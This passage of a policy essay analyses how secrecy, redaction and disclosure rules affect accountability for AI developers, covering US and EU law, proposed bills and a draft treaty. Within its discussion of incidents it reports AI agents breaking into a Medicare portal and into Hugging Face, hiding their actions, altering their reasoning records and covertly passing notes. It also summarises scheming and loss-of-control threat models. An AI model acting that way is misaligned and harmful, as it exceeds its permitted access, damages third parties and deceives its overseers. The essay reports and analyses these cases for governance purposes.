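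The case shows that a US judge may stop a scientific publication if the feared harm is severe enough, but it is a weak precedent for AI. A single trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and this judge had a statute written to restrict such information and a weapon whose effects were well known. The injunction also restrained only one magazine, while other people assembled the same facts. Mark and Scher add that someone who understands a bomb still needs materials that are hard to get, while the barriers to developing AI are much lower.

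### The encryption program

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. US law at the time listed encryption software with weapons, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code where foreigners could read it. His 1995 lawsuit became *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

The district court ruled the following year that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Responsibility for most encryption exports then moved to the Commerce Department, and the case continued against the new rules. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. It also objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for their decisions and did not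 provide for prompt review by a court.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, and in January 2000 the government relaxed the rules. In 2003 the district court dismissed the rest of the case after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling still stands. But it allows regulation of what the code can do, so an AI researcher could not be certain of winning.

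### When cryptographers agreed to a review

Between the two lawsuits, the government and academic cryptographers tried a gentler approach. In 1976, two researchers had published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency, whose work included breaking codes, worried about what else universities might publish. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but lifted it within months, after protests.

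The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for talks. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group. In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Davida, a member, dissented because he thought any such restraint would harm research.

An author could send a manuscript to the agency and to colleagues or a journal at the same time. The agency might ask for changes or a delay and give its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. If they disagreed, a small advisory committee could review the paper, but the author was free to publish anyway. Researchers sent papers, and the agency reportedly objected to few of them.

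The scheme faded as cryptography spread. It was voluntary and did not cover researchers abroad, and banks and software companies increasingly needed strong encryption. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

Voluntary review is good at catching a danger that an author has overlooked and would be glad to remove, but it cannot stop an author who disagrees from publishing. AI companies could use it for attack methods or biological protocols, where most researchers would probably accept a short delay. It would do little to keep general training methods from publication, because a single laboratory that refuses could publish what all the others withhold.

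### Proposals for new limits

Recent proposals go further, but the main bills in Congress restrict AI systems, not papers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from that department, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

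The bill could still stop research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes a provision that bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors say that today's models can automate such research. A university group that downloaded a capable model to study this danger might therefore break the law by possessing it, even if the group could still publish a paper about it. Penalties run to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

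The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, promises clear rules and independent advice from an expert board. It mentions no appeal for developers the department turns down. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Casar has since suggested a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

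A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers of the largest models to take part in federal testing. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill's definition of deployment includes open-source release, so putting a covered model's weights online would trigger the rules.

MIRI's draft treaty is the proposal that most directly limits research and publication. Under the treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as an example of such an agreement, and the treaty's drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

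The drafters include research because better algorithms would undo a limit on computing. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after five years, a training run at the legal limit could match one about 240 times larger today. Ordinary computers would eventually be enough to build dangerous AI, and the drafters do not want governments to monitor those computers.

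Under Article VIII, a central technical body would classify research that brings superintelligence closer, or makes cheating easier to hide, as "controlled" or "banned". Governments would monitor controlled research and prohibit banned research, including funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Article IX adds penalties, interviews with researchers, auditors inside some organisations and a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries.

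Under Article VIII, researchers could ask the body's research division to clarify or change a category. This right is useful, but the same division defines the categories. Inspection reports under Article IX go to the governments that run the agreement, with sensitive information kept confidential, so outsiders could have trouble finding out whether officials had banned useful safety research by mistake. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and accept that governments could abuse parts of the plan, although they expect an unrestricted race to concentrate power even more.

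The draft would also face the constitutional problem that Scher and Mark described two months earlier. The Supreme Court has held since 1957 that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. A US ban on publishing an algorithm would therefore face the prior restraint test even if 190 countries had signed the agreement.

### A European contrast

European law gives governments more power than US law to restrict a publication, but they must justify the restriction as proportionate to the danger. The European Union's export rules exempt "basic scientific research", defined as work without a mainly practical aim, while the US exemption depends more on whether scientists are free to publish. Many AI papers have a practical aim, so the European exemption would cover fewer of them than the US one, although few AI algorithms are currently on the EU's control list. Dutch officials used the EU rules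 in 2012 to demand an export licence before a virologist could publish a paper on bird flu.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, allows prior restraints for national security if they have a basis in law and are necessary in a democratic society. In 1991, the European Court of Human Rights applied that test to the injunctions that had kept British newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*. It accepted the injunctions until the book came out in the United States, but found that they broke the Convention after that because the material was no longer secret. A European government could therefore probably stop a dangerous AI paper more easily than the US government could, but it would struggle to defend the ban once the method had appeared elsewhere.

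## How withheld knowledge weakens accountability

Bovens divided accountability into three steps, and secrecy can interfere with any of them. A forum such as a parliament or a regulator may never learn that something happened. It may hear an explanation but be unable to test it. Or it may decide whether to impose a penalty but be unable to tell the public why.

### Three months before the prime minister knew

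Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament.

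OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

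| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from the second day, staff at Services Australia |

Secrecy therefore accounts for only about a third of the delay. For most of the time, OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done, so a law requiring companies to report what they know would not have shortened that part of the delay. The law would also need to require companies to monitor their models closely enough to notice such actions.

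The 29 days still mattered because the flaw was open throughout. OpenAI explained in its email that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Anyone else who found the flaw might have done the same. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information.

Accountability worked fairly quickly once Australian officials knew about the incident. OpenAI apologised for the incident and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that the company conceded it had botched the handling.

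The prime minister's department led the *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It noted that developers can see more of their models' abilities and risks than anyone else, so the government depends on them for prompt information.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that do not report cyber incidents rapidly or that refuse independent checks of their models. The review also suggested making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

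Australia may find it hard to enforce such rules against a company whose staff and computers are mostly abroad. The review recommends encouraging frontier developers to set up research and training in the country, partly to give the government more leverage over them. That could work, but a government that has sought a company's investment may also be less willing to punish it.

### Explanations that outsiders cannot test

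A company that answers questions about its conduct usually chooses which evidence to show. Its published safety tests mostly help people judge a model that is about to be released, but its staff may run the same model under quite different conditions. In July 2026 Anthropic said its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing, while running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. A regulator who asked about Claude's safety and received only the published tests would have learned little about the conditions of that testing.

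Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, drew a similar conclusion at a briefing in Washington in September, saying that published evaluations "maybe have not been representative" of where companies actually used their models (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Chan inferred this from the incidents and had not compared the tests with the companies' internal records. The evaluator METR did see some of what Anthropic withheld from a public risk report, and judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

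Even an honest company may be unable to fully explain an incident. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had tried to hide what they had done and alter the record of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". An outside investigator would want the original logs as well as the company's summary, and might still not learn everything.

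### Penalties without public reasons

The Commerce Department's June directive against Anthropic was a severe penalty, whatever officials called it, and they never published their evidence. Their reasons may be good, but while those reasons stay secret, other developers cannot learn from them what to avoid, and the public cannot tell whether the penalty was fair. The same problem arises when officials act under the unpublished US framework, which Protect Democracy has sued to obtain, because outsiders cannot compare their decisions with the rules.

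A forum can also decline to punish without explaining why. Several Australian AI experts wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly. His government had released the review's recommendations but withheld the full text, and he suggested it did so for national security reasons.

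In the meantime, the public had to rely on ministers' accounts of the findings. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the review made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". The government has since published the review, and its executive summary is more mixed. It praises procedures for handling malicious attacks but says they were not designed to identify and respond to a novel incident like this one. The delay was short and probably did little lasting harm, but it shows how hard it is to contest an official's summary of a document that nobody else can read.

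### Models that never leave the company

Accountability is hardest for internal deployment, the subject of *AI Behind Closed Doors* by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025). Most of them worked at Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their overseers. They expect that companies will run the most advanced systems internally first, and that some will never be released. A model that can do the work of AI researchers gives its developer a lead over rivals, which may be worth more than the revenue from selling access.

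When a company releases a model to the public, customers complain, researchers look for faults and journalists try it themselves. A model used only by employees doesn't get this outside scrutiny, and legal duties that begin when a company puts a model on the market may not apply either. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 existing and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release, depending on how regulators and courts read it.

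Stix and colleagues worried most about two scenarios:

- **Loss of control.** A company assigns a model to AI research, or even to safety research, without realising that the model is covertly pursuing goals of its own. The work gives the model access to computing power and a hand in building its successors, while its developers see nothing wrong.
- **Hidden concentration of power.** A company uses AI to speed up its own AI research until its systems are far more capable than governments realise. It could then gain economic and political power before democratic institutions had time to respond.

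In 2025 these were mostly forecasts. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies ran internal systems with incomplete safeguards, but acknowledged that there was no public evidence for or against this.

OpenAI says it deliberately left safeguards off in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that its monitoring did not raise the alarm. Gioino reports that the agents had passed notes to one another for months beforehand. These failures are serious, but they do not confirm either scenario, because the agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation, a much smaller aim than taking control of their successors.

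Chan called missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents but did not name a case. Companies have a good reason to switch safeguards off in certain tests, because if a model refuses a dangerous task, testers cannot tell whether it could have done it. But the companies then have to rely on isolation and monitoring, and one or both failed in these incidents. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic co-wrote a paper with Chan and Manning about AI that speeds up its own development, so the two are not hostile outsiders.

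Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test models for covert scheming before using them internally, restrict which employees may use them, and set up an internal oversight board with a monitoring team. They also want companies to share a model's abilities, test results and safety measures with selected government agencies before internal use begins. Sharing this information would do the most for accountability, because an internal board can catch mistakes but depends on the people it oversees and has no duty to anyone outside the company.

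*The California Report* notes that biosecurity rules already govern research inside a laboratory, whether or not the laboratory releases anything. In October 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that AI safeguards should also apply regardless of release. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wrote that they must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Also that month, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

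Accountability now depends heavily on which regulator a company chooses, or is required, to tell. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the European Union's AI Office as well as to the public, while US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Australia did not hear about a June break-in until September. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at LawAI, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". He wants mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal deployment.

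### Governments may find out too late to act

If a harmful practice can be stopped at any time, late disclosure allows more harm but still lets people stop it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), written by a MIRI employee, argues that this may not hold for dangerous AI models. The paper is concerned with models that could cause a catastrophe directly, help people build such models, or do either after someone modifies them.

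His argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but running the finished model takes only a few. Training also leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and the weights of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. A government that hears about a dangerous model before training can stop a large, visible project. If it hears afterwards, it may have to watch every small group of chips that could run the model.

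Barnett concedes that nobody can say where the point of no return lies, and takes this as a reason to act early. He wants governments to require reports on AI abilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and to protect whistleblowers. He also mentions outside audits, interviews with staff, and inspectors based permanently at companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's are at power plants.

Barnett's case for visibility does not depend on MIRI's goal of a halt, because a government that only wanted to slow development or require certain safety methods would also need to know what companies were training. The point about deletion is most persuasive between rival countries, which would demand proof from each other. A government could inspect the data centres of a company on its own territory and might reasonably settle for less than proof, unless the weights had already leaked.

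Officials may also be unable to tell from the reports when to act. Barnett accepts that tests often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. His proposals would mainly inform governments. If officials kept the reports to themselves, they could restrain the companies, but voters would be no better able to judge the officials.

The California Report gives an older example of governments learning late. Energy companies understood the effects of fossil fuels on the climate unusually well and did not fully share what they knew with policymakers or the public. The report cites the British government's Stern Review, which estimated that failing to act on climate change could cost at least 5% of the world's output each year, compared with about 1% for cutting emissions. Secrecy caused only part of the cost of inaction, because independent scientists were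 publishing their own climate research, whereas outsiders can't do equivalent research on an AI model they have never seen.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much large AI developers tell the public. Companies get one point for each of 100 items they disclose. The items cover what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and how people use it and what effects that has.

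| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The averages are not strictly comparable. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which led some to disclose information for the first time. Part of the fall in 2025 comes from harder questions and the addition of new companies, including DeepSeek and xAI.

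The weakest areas of disclosure have changed less. According to the California Report, companies in 2024 averaged 47% for disclosing risks but scored much lower for explaining how they reduce those risks. They averaged 34% for training data and disclosed least about the effects of their models in use. In 2025, training data and effects were again among the areas they disclosed least about, along with the computing power used for training.

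A high score on the index does not mean a company is safe, or even that its disclosures are true. Every item counts equally, so a company can make up for saying nothing about a failed safeguard by publishing its model's size. A low score may sometimes reflect a sensible decision to protect security. The index scores each company on a major model it already offers to others, so a company could get full marks while disclosing nothing about the models it uses only internally. The index is a reasonable measure of the first step of accountability for released models, but it is little help in judging whether anyone can question or punish the company.

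### Empty disclosure and useful secrecy

Some scholars doubt that more disclosure would achieve much, and accuse companies and governments of "transparency washing", or pursuing transparency in place of real change. The California Report discusses this charge and answers that public disclosure gives journalists, researchers and regulators information they can act on, especially if there are clear standards and a plan for using it.

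The Medicare case supports both sides. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 10 September, but the message went to an inbox for public tip-offs and took days to reach anyone with the power to respond. Lawmakers then questioned an executive, the government ordered a review, and ministers promised penalties. Emails tabled at a senator's request also exposed delays inside the government. Disclosure had an effect because a forum with some power received the information and used it. The index's scores are weaker evidence for the California Report's view, since the average rose by 21 points in 2024 without any sign that companies had become easier to hold to account.

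The other reply is that some secrecy protects the public. In the United States, for example, NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety problems for the aviation regulator. Confidentiality encourages people to report mistakes, so the authorities may learn more than they would from a public system. For AI, the California Report proposes publishing general information about risks but giving the details of a particular weakness first to those who can fix it.

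The report also argues that AI companies could disclose much more without sacrificing security or trade secrets. Scores in the 2025 index give this some support, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. But IBM's models are not at the frontier, so it probably had less to protect than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Security can justify delaying a public announcement until engineers have repaired a flaw. In the Australian emails, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. That concern was fair if the portal was still vulnerable, but much weaker if they only wanted to manage the news. Security does not excuse the weeks before OpenAI's email, because only Services Australia could repair the portal and keeping the flaw from it protected nobody.

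## Disclosure duties that allow redactions

Lawmakers can require an AI company to explain how it handles dangerous knowledge without making it publish that knowledge. The company writes a complete document, removes the dangerous or confidential parts, and publishes the rest. It keeps the original or gives it to an authority. Whether anyone can rely on the published version depends mostly on who can compare it with the original.

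Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have adopted disclosure rules that allow redactions for similar reasons, but only the European rules routinely give a regulator the unredacted version.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025, a year after he vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models. The Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

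A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as foreseeable risks that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could happen, for example, if a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

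Section 22757.12(f) allows a developer to redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the removed information for five years.

A company may remove only what is necessary for one of these purposes, so it may not delete a test result just because it is embarrassing. It must also justify its redactions, which lets readers see how much is missing for commercial reasons and how much for safety, a distinction companies often blur in their own announcements. But it has to explain a gap only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it could decline by arguing that the explanation would itself help attackers.

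Nobody outside the company routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary. The Act does not require developers to send the original to the state, and it gives researchers, journalists and the public no way to appeal. Only the Attorney General can sue, and only large developers can be sued, for up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General could argue that a document full of unnecessary redactions is not the "compliant document" the Act requires, and could probably obtain the original during the lawsuit. But the state would first need a reason to suspect the company, which the redacted version may not provide.

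The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that hid a failed safeguard and called it a trade secret might break this rule.

A developer can also leave information out without redacting it, because the Act asks for summaries of risk assessments. On a plain reading, the duties to explain and retain removed material cover only what the developer cuts from the summary. A developer could therefore omit an awkward finding from the first draft without having to explain why. The ban on misleading statements would then be the main protection.

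The public learns least about models that companies use only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public. Amendments removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

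Reports of "critical safety incidents" are also confidential. Developers must submit them within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow enough that OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have qualified, since it apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in comes closer to qualifying, because the definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and those agents reportedly tried to hide what they had done. But OpenAI would have had to report it only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

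The Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a company joins classified federal tests under a contract that forbids it to discuss the results, that contract may override California's requirement to publish them.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would revise it. The revision, the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole text in March 2026. Much of the new text is copied from California's law, and its clause on redactions matches California's almost word for word.

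The New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, the RAISE Act as introduced in 2025, would have required developers to send the Attorney General a redacted safety protocol and provide the unredacted one on request. The Attorney General could then have checked the redacted passages without suing. The amended Act has no such clause. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

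The Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that could restore part of what legislators removed. The office can write detailed rules, and section 1429 says it may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the agency overseeing California's law has no such broad power. The New York office would learn something new only if it required complete frameworks, which it could compare with the published versions.

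New York is stricter than California in several smaller ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk, so general statements are less likely to comply. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they need the office's agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

The clause that exempts internal-use summaries from public records requests seems to cite the wrong section. It cites the section on published documents, but the duty to submit the summaries is in the section on reporting. Someone could try to use this error to obtain the summaries, although a court would probably read the clause as the drafters intended.

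### The European code

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks such as those to public health, security or fundamental rights. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

A company that signs must give the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of approving it. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must also provide a Model Report. The report must include all the relevant test results, how the company ran the tests, the known limits of its safeguards and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use the examples to judge whether a summary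 is fair, and can ask for more.

The public gets much less. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information. The Code doesn't require them to mark or explain the removals, so readers can't tell whether anything was removed, or whether the reason was security or commercial sensitivity. A company doesn't have to publish a Model Report summary if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

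A company may redact even the Model Report it sends to the AI Office if national security laws that bind it require this. An American developer could therefore have to withhold the results of classified US tests from European officials. The Code has no matching exception for the framework, which must describe whether and how governments influence the company's decisions to develop or release a model. European regulators might therefore get information about the US review process that Americans have been unable to obtain in court.

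The AI Act requires officials who hold an unredacted original to keep it confidential, which protects trade secrets, source code and security interests (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. They may still circulate warnings, so they can alert people to a danger without publishing the document that revealed it.

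A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this arrangement favours companies, which can claim trade secrecy with little proof while regulators have to meet a high standard. The post treats "strictly necessary" as a limit on what officials may disclose, but in the Article it limits what they may request. The concern about unproven claims is still reasonable, because the Article sets no test for deciding whether something is a trade secret.

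| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Redacted frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | The same, with more detail required in frameworks | Summaries with parts removed, where publication is necessary |
| Must the developer explain removals? | Yes, as far as the reason for them allows | Yes, on the same terms | No |
| What the authority sees | The published documents, incident reports and confidential summaries on internal use | The same, and possibly complete frameworks if the office makes a rule | The full framework and Model Report, apart from national security redactions |
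| Who can challenge a redaction | The Attorney General, by suing a large developer | The Attorney General, by suing a large developer | The AI Office, which can compare the versions. The Code gives the public no procedure |

American readers are entitled to know that text has been redacted, but officials don't routinely read that text. European officials do read it, but the public may not know that it exists. A law could easily require developers both to explain their redactions, as the state laws do, and to file the original with officials, as Europe does.

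*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which helped shape SB 53, described its approach as "trust but verify" and called for ways to check companies' safety claims independently. SB 53 requires companies to publish much more than before, but it relies mostly on trust for the material they redact.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

California's Act has applied since January 2026. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must report to legislators each year on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. New York's Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and the first annual report on incidents under it is due a year later.

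In Europe, the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers, including requesting information and ordering recalls. The AI Office has therefore been able to compel companies to hand over information they left out for only a few months.

Federal action could also override the state laws. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and his administration's later policy framework calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development. In April 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need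 an act of Congress or a win in court.

Federal rules could also replace part of the state laws with the states' agreement, because both states let officials accept a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as their own. New York would still receive copies of the reports, but California's Act does not require copies. If the federal government received the reports and kept them as secret as its model review framework, Californian officials could know less than they do now.

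### What makes a redaction honest

A redaction can mislead readers even when the reason for it is good. The examples that Anthropic withheld from its 2026 risk report lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring. Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring, even if every withheld example was too sensitive to publish. A note saying "examples removed for security reasons" would have been accurate but would not have corrected that impression. METR corrected it by publishing its own conclusion.

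An explanation should therefore say what kind of evidence is missing and whether it supports or weakens the published conclusions. For example, "We removed three examples, all of which show the monitor failing" is very informative to a legislator but of little use to an attacker.

This invented example contrasts a careful redaction with a poor one. A company has tested whether its model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure.

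| Full document | Careful public version | Poor public version |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 novices succeeded with the model, and 4 of 40 without it | Both figures | "Results removed for public safety" |
| The steps where the model helped most | "Removed for public safety: the steps where the model helped" | Nothing, and no sign of a gap |
| The filter blocked 96% of dangerous requests but missed most of those written in one particular format | The 96%, and a note that the company has removed details of a serious weakness until it is repaired | "The filter performed well" |
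| The cost of the filter's training data | "Removed as a trade secret" | Nothing, and no sign of a gap |

A legislator who reads the careful version learns how large the risk is and that the filter has a hole. A criminal learns that the model helps novices, which is worth something, but not how to use it. The poor version would probably break the state laws, because it leaves two gaps unmarked and describes the filter misleadingly. Under the European code, the unmarked gaps might be acceptable in a public summary, as long as the AI Office had the full text.

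Keeping the original for five years helps only if the company does not alter it. The company could publish a cryptographic hash of the original with the redacted document, at almost no cost, so that an inspector could later confirm that the original had not changed. Anthropic used hashes in a similar way, to prove later what it knew about unrepaired software flaws. If the removed part is short, such as a single number, an outsider could find it by trying every likely value and comparing the hashes. To prevent this, the company would need to add random text to the original before computing the hash, and keep that text with the original. None of the three sets of rules requires companies to publish such a hash.

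### What software security offers as a model

Computer security researchers have argued about partial disclosure for decades. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) looked for lessons for AI in that history. They trace the case for openness to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtained the system. They concede that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder, but object to relying on secrecy as the main protection because it leaves flaws for others to find and keeps away people who might have fixed them.

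Security researchers mostly settled on coordinated disclosure, a compromise between silence and immediate publication. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows some time for a repair, and then publishes whether or not the maker agrees. The private warning protects users while they are vulnerable, and the later publication informs everyone affected and teaches other engineers what to avoid.

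The deadline means that a company has to explain why it needs more time. Without one, a researcher needs the company's permission to publish, and the company can delay forever. The European code sets a deadline for findings from outside evaluators who test a model already on the market. A company may not delay publication of these findings for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

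The redaction rules for companies' own documents have no such deadline. A developer in California may remove the details of an unrepaired weakness, repair it the following month and never publish the details. After five years it may destroy the only copy. Legislators could require developers to review each security redaction after a fixed period and publish whatever is no longer dangerous. Trade secrets would need separate treatment, since they can stay valuable for much longer.

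Coordinated disclosure works less well for a dangerous ability than for a flaw, which engineers can usually correct without losing anything useful. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen may be using the same knowledge that makes it helpful to a vaccine researcher. The developer can train the model to refuse, or filter its answers, but the ability may remain, and another jailbreak may bring it out. If anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot repair the copies. A disclosure deadline would then press the company for a repair it cannot make, and when the deadline passed, attackers would get the details while the danger remained.

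A specific jailbreak of a model that runs on the developer's own computers is much more like an ordinary software flaw. The developer can block it for everyone at once, so a publication deadline suits it well. If an ability can't be fixed, it makes more sense to set a deadline for telling the regulator and the public that it exists than for publishing the method.

The comparison is also limited because, as Hall and colleagues note, drawing on Bruce Schneier, open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the problems they find. Likewise, a published framework is not much better than a secret one if no expert reads it. In their view, however, most people can benefit from openness about a technology without understanding it, because experts, certifiers and regulators can use what is disclosed to set standards that protect everyone.

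Hall and colleagues also recommend listing the threats a system does not protect against as well as those it does, as security engineers do. This would improve many AI safety documents. An AI company could publish a similar list for each model, with entries such as "we did not test whether this model can help with chemical weapons". It might need to redact a few entries that would show attackers a weakness they could exploit. The rest would be useful to overseers and would probably do the company no harm beyond some embarrassment.

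### Public safety cases and training figures

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers can set it out as a chain of claims so that readers can challenge each one. For example, a company might argue that its model cannot do serious harm because it lacks certain abilities, and that its failure on certain tests shows it lacks them.

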